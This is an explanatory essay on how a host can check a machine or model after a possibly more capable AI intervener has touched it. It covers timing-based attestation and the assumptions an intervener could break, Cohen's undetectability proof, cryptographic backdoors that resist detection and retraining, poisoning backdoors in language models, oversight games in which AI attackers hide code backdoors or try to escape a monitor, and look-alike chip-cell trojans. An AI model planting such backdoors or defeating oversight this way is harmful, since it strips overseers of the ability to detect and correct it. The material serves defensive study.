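*TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (Doku and Dinda, 2025) describes a working prototype, based on Gligor and Woo's polynomials, that runs on an ordinary ARM development board. The owner records a snapshot of the correct memory and registers on a clean device and times the test there. Later, a suspect device of the same model restores the snapshot and runs the test while a separate microcontroller times it over a cable.

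The test reads 192 kilobytes of fast memory inside the main chip 500 times, in a scrambled order, and takes about 9.6 seconds. Malware that stays in this memory displaces content the test needs, so it must fetch that content from somewhere slower on every pass, and the delays add up. Once the fast memory has passed the test, the code in it checks the board's 4 gigabytes of main memory against a stored hash.

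Doku and Dinda tested the smallest malware they could imagine, a single instruction, by swapping one word in and out on each pass. They ran the clean system and two versions of the attack 50 times each. The clean running times had a standard deviation of 185 microseconds. One version of the attack kept the displaced word in main memory, which added about 4,000 microseconds. The other kept it in a faster area used for input and output, which added about 1,000.

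They then tried three statistical rules for separating clean runs from attacks. None missed an attack. The only reported false alarms came from one rule, at a rate of 9% in the comparison with the faster attack.

The false alarm figures are hard to accept. One rule flags any run outside the middle 95% of clean runs, so it should flag roughly 5% of them, yet its reported rate is zero. Another rule's rate varies from 0% to 9% depending on the attack, although false alarms can occur only in clean runs. The absence of misses is more convincing, because even the smaller delay is more than five standard deviations. On the count alone, though, 50 attacks without a miss are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

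A test of the full memory took almost half an hour and gave a less clear result. The attack's delay was more than 200 times the standard deviation, but one of the two statistical tests gave a p-value of 0.097, which is too high to count as a significant difference by the usual standard. A delay that large should have produced a much clearer result unless there were very few runs.

More importantly, the researchers chose the attack themselves, just as Wheeler's corrupted compiler came from his own side. A delay of 1,000 microseconds is about 0.01% of the running time. If the delay grows in proportion to the number of displaced words, an intervener that did the calculation 1% faster could hide nearly 100 of them. Doku and Dinda give good reasons, though not a proof, to think that their hand-written program is as fast as possible on this simple processor.

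Their paper calls the system "the first truly unconditional mechanism" for establishing a software root of trust. That claim is too strong. Its guarantee has conditions that Gligor and Woo's does not:

- Every peripheral that can write directly to memory must be trusted or verifiably disabled, whereas Gligor and Woo test all the controllers together.
- The time limit comes from statistics on a clean device, with no proven minimum for the real processor.
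- In the faster mode, main memory depends on a fixed hash that anyone can read in the public snapshot. An intervener with unlimited computing power could construct different contents with the same hash. Gligor and Woo choose their hash function at random at the time of the check.

The device must also have no way of sending a message to another computer, because the test lasts 9.6 seconds, far longer than a message takes. Doku and Dinda list most of these conditions, and elsewhere they more fairly call their prototype the first working implementation of the idea.

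### What a more capable intervener would attack

In Gligor and Woo's setting, the intervener may have controlled all the machine's software and firmware, and its malware may still be running. A separate device attached to the machine runs the check. An intervener that can't break the protocol's mathematics would try to make one of the protocol's assumptions false.

| Assumption | How an intervener could break it | What the host can do |
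|---|---|---|
| Nobody has changed the hardware | Add memory or a faster processor, which requires someone on site | Inspect the machine physically |
| The specifications are correct | Use memory or instructions that the specifications omit | Choose simple hardware with open designs |
| The verifier is honest and its numbers are random | Tamper with the verifier, or learn to predict its numbers | Use a verifier that the intervener never reached |
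| Timing is exact | Run a faster program, or raise the processor's speed | Set the limit from a clean machine running at top speed |
| Nobody helps from outside | Have another computer calculate the answer | Isolate the machine, or set a limit too short for a reply |

The specifications are probably a remote AI's best target, because its knowledge of undiscovered flaws is still useful there. The proof covers every program that could run on the machine the specifications describe. If the real chip has an area of memory that the specifications omit, malware can sit there and the machine still passes. The forged AMD microcode suggests another risk, since someone who can redefine a processor's instructions might give it one that the proof doesn't cover.

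Suppose the host thinks there is a 5% chance that the intervener can break one of these assumptions, and that it would do so if it left residue. If the host put the chance of residue at 20% before the test, a pass lowers that to about 1.2%, however many times the host repeats the test. The figure of 1 in 60 million applies only if the host is certain of all five assumptions.

The protocol also faces practical obstacles. Gligor and Woo only envision a verifier attached to the machine's main internal connection, with direct access to every component. Doku and Dinda warn that on modern Intel-type computers, locked firmware that owners can't examine can interrupt any program at any time. The server in the opening example may well be one of these computers. If the owner rents it as a virtual machine in someone else's data centre, there is nothing to attach a verifier to.

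### What a pass leaves open

When the test succeeds, the machine's memory and registers hold exactly what the verifier put there. The test doesn't cover the disks, but the host can now load a trusted program to overwrite them. The test gives the host a firmer starting point than secure boot does, because it doesn't depend on a manufacturer's key or on firmware that the intervener may have changed.

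After that, as with any rebuild, restoring the customer database and the website can bring residue back, any flaw the intervener used may remain, and the owner still has to replace every secret the intervener could have copied.

Gligor and Woo's protocol does not establish whether the software itself is trustworthy. They suggest starting with a small program that has been mathematically proved correct, but almost everything else a working server runs is too large for such a proof. After the AI's repair, the test can confirm that the machine holds the exact code the owner approved. The owner still has to inspect that code for backdoors, and inspection provably cannot detect some of them.

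## Proofs that inspection can fail: Cohen's virus and undetectable backdoors

Suppose the server owner has met every condition so far: the machine has passed Gligor and Woo's test, the inspection tools run on a computer the AI never touched, and the owner has a complete copy of the code the AI wrote. The owner now only has to determine what that code will do, but inspection can fail even at this. Fred Cohen, a computer scientist who ran early experiments with computer viruses, proved in the 1980s that no program can correctly identify every virus. In 2022 four cryptographers showed how to plant a backdoor in an AI model that no feasible inspection would detect.

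### A virus that contradicts its detector

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) describes five attacks on a shared Unix computer, each of which gained full control in under an hour. Cohen defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly modified copy of itself. He then asks whether a detector could always recognise one.

Suppose somebody has a perfect detector, D. For any program, D eventually stops and answers correctly whether that program is a virus. An attacker could then write a program V that works like this:

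1. V runs D on V's own code.
2. If D answers "virus", V exits without infecting anything.
3. If D answers "not a virus", V infects another program.

If D answers "virus", V infects nothing, so V is not a virus and D is wrong. If D answers "not a virus", V infects a program, so D is wrong again. Therefore, no perfect detector can exist. The argument doesn't depend on how D works, so a faster computer or a cleverer programmer wouldn't help. V can obtain its own code for D to examine, just as Thompson's corrupted compiler could reproduce itself.

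If V opens a hidden administrator account in step 3 instead of infecting other programs, the same reasoning shows that no program can detect every backdoor.

Cohen also considered detectors that watch what a program does instead of reading its code. By his definition, a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus, though a legitimate one. Whether it does harm depends on what someone gives it to compile. The detector would have to examine those inputs to recognise the dangerous ones, which is the same problem as detecting a virus by reading its code.

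### Rice's theorem and harmful programs

Rice's theorem extends this to almost any question about a program's behaviour. If a property depends only on what a program does with its inputs, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length or hash.

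In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) list several questions that Rice's theorem makes undecidable, meaning no program can answer them correctly in every case. One is whether a program accepts exactly one input. This is close to the server owner's problem, because a login program with a backdoor accepts a second password.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the same idea to AI in a paper published in a journal in 2021. A program could run another program, T, and cause harm if and only if T finishes. A perfect test for harm would therefore reveal whether T finishes, whatever T is, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general test can do that. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligent AI, where containing it means blocking its actions when they would harm people and allowing them otherwise.

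The theorem is correct, but that definition makes its conclusion seem stronger than it is. A host that blocks everything it can't show to be safe will let no harm through, though it will also block many useful actions. Similarly, a detector that may answer "don't know" can give that answer for Cohen's program V without contradiction, and the host then deletes V. Cohen thought people might accept a detector that flagged some innocent programs and missed some viruses, provided it caught many others.

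### What the proof leaves open

Evans wrote in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017) that "Impossible doesn't mean hopeless". Cohen's theorem is about all possible programs, but the server owner has only one repair to inspect. If the repair is a ten-line script, the owner may well be able to prove that it is harmless.

Cohen pointed out that a detector can be built for any particular virus, but every detector misses some virus. His example was a virus that marks each infected file with 1234567 on the first line. A scanner that looks for this line catches the virus, but an attacker who knows about the scanner can evade it by changing the line to 123456.

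So it matters whether the virus or the detector is written last. V defeats D because its author had D while writing V. If the host writes a new detector after the intervener has withdrawn, V contains nothing that contradicts it, and Cohen's proof does not produce a single virus that defeats every detector. But the host still has to find a working detector without knowing what to look for.

Undecidability can also hinder the intervener. Thompson's compiler had to recognise the login program to corrupt it. Cohen suggested writing a new login program and a new compiler so different from the originals that the corrupted compiler wouldn't recognise them. His standard was that the best AI program of the day couldn't match the old and new versions in the time the compiler takes to run. That standard becomes harder to meet as AI improves, especially if the intervener is the best AI of the day.

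These theorems assume unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle a larger computer could check them all. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept this in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* but point out that even a million bits of memory have 2^1,000,000 possible states. They suggest 2⁸⁰ as a realistic limit on the number of cases to check. A computer that checked a billion billion cases a second would need two weeks for 2⁸⁰. It would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try every possible 32-character input to a program, at 8 bits per character. Exhaustive checking is therefore practical only for very small programs.

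A more useful reply is that the host can restrict which programs it accepts. Melo and colleagues propose starting with a few components proved to have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. In one of their examples, a second program checks each output of an AI model and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless default. An AI agent that runs in a loop might never reach this check, so they would also force it to halt after a fixed number of steps. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the checking program. A host facing a more capable intervener may not know what to reject.

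Alfonseca and colleagues think restricted programs can't solve their problem, because a superintelligent AI would need a general programming language and information about the whole world to be useful. Even if that is true of the AI, what it leaves behind can still be restricted. The server owner could let an unrestricted AI diagnose the crashes and then accept only changes to a short list of settings, or code in a language too simple to hide much. The owner could also require a proof that a small program can check. Some repairs won't fit these limits.

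### A backdoor that only a key can open

Cohen's proof allows that a detector written later might succeed. A cryptographic backdoor makes that much less likely, because finding its trigger would require breaking the cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company called Snoogle to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the model on its own records and finds it as accurate as promised. But Snoogle can get any application approved by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount, and it sells this as a service.

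A simple version of the backdoor uses a checksum. Snoogle divides the numbers in an application into n groups and secretly chooses "odd" or "even" for each group. The altered model counts how many numbers in each group are zero or above. If every count is odd or even as chosen, the sign of one additional number decides the model's answer. Otherwise the model answers normally.

An ordinary application matches the whole list with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a trillion with 40 groups. A tester who tried a million random applications would have about a one in a million chance of triggering the backdoor. Snoogle can make any application match by flipping the sign of at most one number in each group. But anyone who reads the model can find the secret list and use it too.

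A digital signature removes this weakness. The altered model splits each input into three parts: the ordinary content w, the answer y that the attacker wants, and a possible signature s.

altered model(w, y, s) = y, if s is a valid signature of w and y together

altered model(w, y, s) = the original model's answer, otherwise

The model contains only the public key, which can test signatures but can't create them. Without the private key, no efficient procedure can find even one input for which the altered and original models give different answers. This is true even if the tester has both models and can query them as often as is feasible, so a host with a trustworthy copy of the original gains nothing by comparing their answers. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones either.

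This undetectability by queries depends only on the assumption that one-way functions exist, which is standard in cryptography. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that an inspector who can read the weights, the numbers that make up the model, may notice the part that tests signatures. They show that a network only four layers deep can carry out some signature tests, which might make the backdoor easier to disguise, but they don't prove that it would go unnoticed.

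### When the inspector can see every weight

Their other construction is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. It works on a simpler kind of network, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and only the last layer learns from data. Each unit in the first layer calculates

cos(2π(g·x + b))

where x is the input, g is a list of random numbers, b is a random shift, and g·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The last layer combines the units, and the sign of the total gives the answer.

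An honest trainer draws g from a bell curve. The attacker chooses a secret list of numbers, k, and draws g in such a way that g·k is always very close to a whole number plus a half. Since half a turn reverses the sign of a cosine,

cos(2π(g·(x + k) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b))

Adding k to any input therefore reverses every unit, which reverses the model's answer. To anyone who doesn't know k, the attacker's numbers look like ordinary draws from a bell curve. Telling the two apart efficiently would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

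| | Signature backdoor | Random-number backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models it works on | Any classifier | Simple networks with a random first layer |
| What the inspector can have and still miss it | Unlimited feasible queries | Queries, all the weights and the training data |
| What the proof assumes | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| What triggered inputs give away | Nothing that helps make new ones | The key, once someone sees an input before and after the change |

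The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A bank that verified every other step of the training would still receive a backdoored model. To prevent this, it would have to supply the random numbers itself or verify where they came from.

With this second backdoor, any efficient check flags altered models at practically the same rate as clean ones. A clean result therefore shouldn't change the owner's estimate of the chance that something was left behind.

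The attacker needs only a secret key, not more intelligence or computing power than the host. A weak intervener could plant such a backdoor in the systems of a much stronger host, so closing the capability gap would not solve this problem.

Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Ordinary training data contains no valid signatures, so training typically doesn't change the part of the model that checks for them. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make any network resist further training. They combine three copies of it into a new network that outputs the majority vote. A small change to one weight can affect at most one vote, so the output stays the same. The usual training method changes a weight only if a small change to it would improve the output, so it leaves all the weights as they are. An owner who tried to retrain such a model would notice that it wasn't changing.

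Goldwasser and colleagues prove full-weight undetectability only for two kinds of simple network, the one above and a similar one whose proof relies on a different hard problem. They don't prove it for large language models. They also leave open whether the random-number backdoor could survive further training, and whether one backdoor could combine the advantages of both constructions.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

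*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing a suspect model's answers with answers that don't depend on any backdoor. The paper compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs, an analogy it credits to Or Zamir, one of the four cryptographers behind the 2022 result.

They illustrate it with a program that is supposed to add numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add 37 and 45 modulo 100, the user chooses a random number, say 80, and asks the program for 37 + 80, which is 17, and 45 − 80, which is 65. The user then asks for 17 + 65, which is 82, the correct answer. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of error becomes very small, even though the user never learns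 which inputs were bad.

A similar method works for models that predict a number, if the true answers are close to a linear function of the input. To get a reliable answer for input x, the defender chooses two random inputs that lie on a straight line with x, runs the model on both, and extrapolates from its answers to x. The defender repeats this and takes the median. Each random input is typical on its own, and an attacker can't corrupt the answers to most typical inputs without making the model visibly inaccurate.

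Goldwasser et al. (2022) studied another defence, which averages the model's answers over inputs close to x. It fails if the attacker has corrupted the answers on all of those inputs.

The line method magnifies small errors. A suspect model with 100 input numbers must usually be accurate to within 1/2,000 of the error the owner will tolerate in the final answer. The paper gives a similar method for polynomials.

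For some yes-or-no tasks, the defender can build a complete clean model. This works when the true answers depend mostly on a limited number of simple patterns in the input, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender queries the suspect model to find out which patterns matter, then measures the strength of each one from fresh, correctly labelled data. Using the suspect model saves work in finding the patterns, but none of the new model's numbers come from it.

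The guarantee depends on the true answers having the right form and on the model's accuracy, which the defender can easily measure with random samples. It makes no security assumption about the model. This suits a host with a more capable intervener, because even an intervener who chose everything about the model didn't choose the facts it predicts. But the method covers few tasks. Nobody has shown that correct answers from a language model, or correct behaviour from a web server, have such a simple form. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

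### Catching the trigger when someone uses it

A host could also leave the backdoor in place and try to recognise the input that triggers it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function and the distribution its inputs come from.
2. Chance selects one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker produces an altered function that gives a different answer to the trigger and agrees with the clean function on almost all other inputs.
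4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

If the function belongs to a class that a computer can learn efficiently from examples, the defender can win. It trains several new functions on small samples of the suspect function's answers. The trigger is rare, so most samples contain no altered answers. The defender then raises an alarm if the new functions' vote differs from the suspect function's answer.

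For decision trees, the defence is even simpler. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and returns the answer at the end of the branch the input follows. The defender rejects any input that reaches the end of an unusually long branch. If inputs are evenly distributed, each further test halves the share that follows a branch, so an altered answer that affects very few inputs must be far down a branch in either the clean tree or the altered one. Random inputs seldom get that far in the clean tree. In a tree with 1,000 endings, fewer than one random input in a million reaches an ending at least 30 tests deep.

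By contrast, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can win for all general programs, assuming that one-way functions exist and that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. Such obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two programs with identical behaviour the scrambled version came from.

The attacker starts with a scrambled program whose answers look random, then makes a version that stores the answer to the trigger separately. The two versions behave identically, so the scrambling hides the change. The attacker then reverses the stored answer. The rest of the program contains no usable information about the correct answer, so the defender can't tell that the stored one is wrong, even with both the program and the trigger.

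The server owner is in a somewhat better position than this defender. The answers in the proof look random, so nobody knows independently what they should be. The owner, however, knows that a login program should refuse a password that nobody set, and could find out from a log kept on another computer that it accepted one. But the owner could find this out only after someone had used the backdoor.

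The positive results also assume that the trigger is chosen at random. Without this assumption, the defender's task can be hopeless. For example, suppose each function answers 1 to a single input and 0 to all others. An attacker who can choose the trigger before the clean function can make the alteration move the 1 from one input to another, so that the clean and altered functions look equally normal. A real intervener would choose its own trigger, so these defences don't automatically carry over. Goldwasser and her 2024 co-authors let the attacker choose the input but assume that nature sets the task, which Christiano and colleagues leave to the attacker.

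### Detecting backdoors in language models

Researchers usually plant backdoors in language models by adding training examples that pair a trigger with a bad response, which the model learns to connect. These backdoors are cruder than the cryptographic ones. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor planted only through the labels of such examples can't have the protection of a secret key. The model has to learn from the examples which inputs count as triggers, so a defender with the model and equally many labelled examples can learn the same rule by repeating the training.

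Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When recovering the key was a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

This reassures a host whose intervener could add training data but couldn't touch the model. It doesn't help much if the intervener had root access, because Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover backdoors written directly into the weights or planted through the random numbers used in training. The defender also needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. Kaneko notes that these come from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from investigations after an incident. A host that has only just regained its system will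 usually have none.

Cruder triggers can be easier to find because they are imprecise. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses in the models tested, which gives a searcher more than one way to find the backdoor. A signature backdoor lacks this weakness because nearly valid signatures don't activate it.

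In February 2026 Microsoft researchers released a preprint on a scanner called Trigger-in-the-Haystack. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes how the scanner works and tests the idea behind it. The scanner has the suspect model generate text without a prompt. If the model memorised the training examples used to plant the backdoor, some of that text may contain the trigger.

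The test used a model with a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. The test covered only one backdoor, with an unusual trigger that combined a tone and a topic, and a model might repeat a fixed phrase more readily. But the scanner relies on the model having memorised something. If an intervener writes a signature test directly into the weights, there are no poisoned examples to memorise, and the model doesn't contain the private key used to make triggers.

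Researchers can also look at a model's internal activity. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Features of the internal activity distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the triggers and could compare prompts with and without them, which a host can't do until it has found a trigger. Some features that detected the trigger also did not control the change of language, so suppressing the features that respond to a trigger may leave the behaviour in place.

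### Comparing and rebuilding

No general inspection method can certify arbitrary code or an arbitrary model as clean when it comes from an intervener that wants to hide something. A host that kept a reference copy doesn't need to inspect the parts that should have stayed the same, because it can compare them with the copy.

Any computer can tell whether two files contain the same bytes by reading through them once, but Cohen proved that no program can always tell whether two programs behave the same way. Suppose a detector could. Someone could then write two programs, differing in one line, that each run the detector on the pair and act so that its answer is wrong. If the detector classifies them as equivalent, one prints 1 and the other prints 0. If it classifies them as different, neither prints anything, so they behave identically.

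The same applies to AI models. Queries can't expose a signature backdoor, and the random-number backdoor is undetectable to a customer who has never had a clean version of the model. But if an intervener altered a model that the host had already backed up, comparing its weights with the backup would reveal the change, and restoring the backup would remove it.

These proofs also don't apply to rebuilding. Cohen noted that deleting every file written after a certain date would remove any virus that arrived later, even if the host had no way to detect it. But the date is hard to choose, and if the virus waits a long time before doing anything noticeable, the host may have to delete its backups too. A host that has no clean copy of a model can train a new one, using its own random numbers and data it has reason to trust, though this may cost far more than checking the old one.

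Neither method can approve the AI's repair. The owner could borrow an idea from the method that rebuilds a model from its important patterns, and take from the AI only a pointer to the cause of the crashes. The owner would then confirm the cause on a test machine and write a separate fix. This works if the owner can understand the fault once it has been pointed out. Otherwise, the owner must either run code that nobody can vouch for or live with the crashes.

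## Experiments on finding planted backdoors as the capability gap widens

Cohen's proof and the cryptographic backdoors show that inspection can fail, but not how often. The server owner needs the detection rate to know that, which is d in the formula for a clean result. Researchers can estimate d by planting backdoors and counting how many a searcher finds. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) also studies how the odds of detection change as the AI model hiding something becomes more capable than the model looking for it.

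### Ratings for attackers and overseers

Engels and colleagues had AI models play four games, each between an overseer and an attacker trying to get past it. They measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the attacker's rating in a game is A and the overseer's is O, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400))

The overseer has a 50% chance when the ratings are equal, 24% when the attacker leads by 200 points, and 9% when the attacker leads by 400.

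Each model has a separate rating for each role in each game. The researchers also used its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, as its general rating. The capability gap is the difference between two models' general ratings, so a gap of 400 points doesn't necessarily give the overseer a 9% chance of winning, because general ability may help a lot in one game and hardly at all in another.

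To link the two ratings, Engels and colleagues assume that a model below some general rating g₁ cannot really play the game, and that above some higher rating g₂ extra ability brings no benefit. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe, for example, always draw. Between those points, skill rises in a straight line:

E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

Here E₁ is the game rating of a model that can barely play, and α is the slope. A test of this formula used a game in which players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a count, and the first to reach 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and their ratings roughly followed the expected pattern, levelling off once the programs used the winning strategy.

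### Hiding a backdoor in a short program

The game closest to the server owner's problem is Backdoor Code. It uses 225 Python programs that solve competition-level programming problems, and each round has three steps:

1. The attacker suggests five ideas for a backdoor, picks the most promising and alters the program.
2. The attacker names an input that triggers the backdoor. The altered program must give a wrong answer to that input and still pass the program's original tests. The attacker gets up to five tries.
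3. The researchers remove all comments from the code. The overseer then judges five times whether the program contains a backdoor, and the majority decides.

The attacker wins only if the backdoor works and the overseer misses it. Models with higher general ratings did better in both roles, but the attackers' ratings rose faster.

More capable models won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those written by more capable models were no more likely to escape notice, so their higher win rate may be less worrying for a less capable host than it seems. Even the strongest attackers won only about half their rounds against the weakest overseers.

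The overseer also had an easier job than a real inspector. The scoring did not penalize false alarms, so an overseer that flagged every program as suspicious would never lose. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that many of the backdoors would be obvious to a person, and that real attacks can be spread over several files.

### A gap of 400 points

The other three games have less to do with finding something left behind. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer through discussion and votes. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks one. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens.

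| Game | Attacker's skill as general ability rises | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Overseer's estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Stays flat | Rises | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises steeply | Rises slowly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stays mostly flat | Rises | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so 51.7% in Debate is close to failure.

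The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two were 400 points apart. Engels and colleagues obtained the success rates for that gap by extending the fitted lines, which assumes that skill doesn't level off. That assumption is doubtful for Backdoor Code, because the attackers improved by getting more of their backdoors to work, and that share can't exceed 100%. The 10% could therefore be too pessimistic, unless attackers beyond the tested range also become better at hiding their backdoors. The 10% also includes overseer wins where the attacker fails to produce a working backdoor, so it isn't a detection rate.

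### Oversight in several steps

The success rates in the table already include help from intermediate models. A trusted weak model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker for one stronger still, and so on up to the model people want to check. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Engels and colleagues give a simple formula for the case in which a point of general rating adds one point of skill in both roles. Let G be the general gap between the first overseer and the final attacker. Let a be the overseer's lead in the game when both sides have the same general rating. With n equal steps, the chance that all of them succeed is

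p(n) = [1 + 10^((G/n − a)/400)]⁻ⁿ

For a gap of 800 points, the formula gives these results:

| Steps | Overseer has a 400-point lead at equal ability | Neither side has a lead at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

Smaller steps make each check easier but add more checks that can fail. They help only in games that favor the overseer when both sides are equally capable, and even then the benefit peaks, at four steps in this example. In Backdoor Code, according to the fitted lines, the overseer has the advantage at low general ratings and the attacker has it at high ones. Two steps are therefore best for a middle range of capability gaps, and one step is best for larger gaps.

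The formula assumes the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues accept that this may be wrong, because an error early in the chain could make later errors more likely. A host would also need intermediate models that the intervener had not altered.

### Altered chips and the design they should match

In Backdoor Code, the overseer never sees the original program. Puschner, Moos and colleagues in Germany and Belgium tested the opposite situation in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They had a complete record of what should be on a computer chip and looked for changes that a dishonest factory might make to it.

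Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers altered chip designs because they could not alter finished chips. Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips and had them made, then changed his design files so that they no longer quite matched the chips. His colleagues searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

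A chip consists largely of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation. Filler cells take up the space between them. Each chip had ten discrepancies at random positions. Some made it look as if the factory had added a logic cell where the design had only filler, and others as if it had replaced one logic cell with another.

The searchers ground and etched away the back of each chip and photographed the bottom layer with an electron microscope, which took between 23 and 53 hours per chip. A program lined up the pictures with the design file, then checked whether each cell looked like another cell on the same chip with the same label. The NSA used the same method on the embassy's typewriters, except that here the examples of correct parts came from the chip being checked.

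| Smallest feature on the chip | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nanometres | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nanometres | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nanometres | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The program found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the chip with the smallest features. It also raised 517 false alarms, which is few enough for people to check by hand. Dust or debris caused some of them.

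### Cells that look the same

Puschner and colleagues hoped that better microscopes and algorithms would catch the remaining changes. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images to find out whether this was likely. Their method records the positions of the vias, tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots. It averages up to 50 examples of each type of cell to remove noise, then checks whether a suspect cell matches another type better than the type in the design.

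On the original test, this method missed none of the changes. It raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips but more on the 65-nanometre chip, where the program mistook bright flaws in the images for vias.

But Moos had chosen the altered cells at random, which a knowledgeable attacker would not do. Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells that do different things but have identical patterns of vias. The 28-nanometre chip had five such pairs, and the 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one each. In most pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other. If a factory swapped the two, no algorithm could detect the change by comparing these images.

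To show what such a swap could do, they replaced two cells in the 28-nanometre version of a small processor design called Ibex. The altered processor would give every program the highest level of privilege, so any program could read secret keys or bypass the operating system's protections. They did not manufacture it. Ordinary use would expose this crude backdoor as soon as a program did something the processor should have blocked.

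More expensive imaging that shows how the maker treated the silicon might distinguish some of these cells. Dorschel and colleagues suggest a cheaper remedy, a form of prior restriction in which the designer avoids every cell that has a look-alike. For the 28-nanometre chip, this excluded nine types of cell and increased the area of their processor by 0.013%. A dishonest factory could still insert the excluded cells, but they would not resemble anything in the design.

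### How much the reference explains

The chip searchers found 92.5% of the changes, while the estimate for overseers in Backdoor Code is 10%. The difference should not be attributed entirely to the design file, because the person who altered the chip designs was no more capable than the searchers and was not trying to exploit weaknesses in the search. The 10% is also extrapolated and does not count detections.

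No experiment has isolated the effect of giving the overseer a reference copy. But if the overseer in Backdoor Code had the original program, an ordinary comparison tool would list every altered line. The game involves no legitimate changes, so the overseer would win even against a far more capable attacker. In that game, a reference copy would probably matter more than any realistic improvement in the overseer.

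The chips are harder to check than files because the searcher has to photograph them, whereas a computer can read a file exactly. The searchers had a complete reference for all four chips but missed half the replaced cells on the smallest one. Better analysis found those cells, but no analysis of these images can find a swap between cells that look identical, so even a searcher with a complete reference needs a measurement that registers the change.

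The chip comparison also needs examples of correct cells, which the design file doesn't provide. It takes them from the suspect chip, so it works only if the factory left most cells of each type unaltered.

### AI agents searching compiled programs

Hosts often have neither a program's source code nor a clean copy of the program. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, tested whether AI agents could find backdoors in this situation. They planted backdoors by hand in open-source network software, including a web server and a program that assigns addresses to devices on a network. They gave the agents the compiled programs and tools such as Ghidra, which turns machine code into approximate source code. In most tasks, the agent had to locate the backdoor, so correctly guessing that one existed wasn't enough.

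The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 49% of the time. Grabowski and colleagues call these backdoors relatively obvious and say a skilled person could find them fairly easily. They also gave the agents clean programs, and across all the models, the agents reported a nonexistent problem in 28% of those tests.

In one successful run, Claude Opus 4.5 took less than five minutes to find a backdoor that made the web server run any command hidden in a web request. The agent listed the functions that each part of the server imports from the operating system and noticed one that runs commands. It traced this to a function still named li_check_debug_header and treated the name as further evidence of a backdoor. A careful intervener would have removed the name or chosen a less suspicious one.

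A failed run on dnsmasq, the address-assigning program, is more worrying. The backdoor ran any command sent to dnsmasq in a certain type of network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran commands, but assumed it was dnsmasq's legitimate feature for running scripts and never checked where the command came from.

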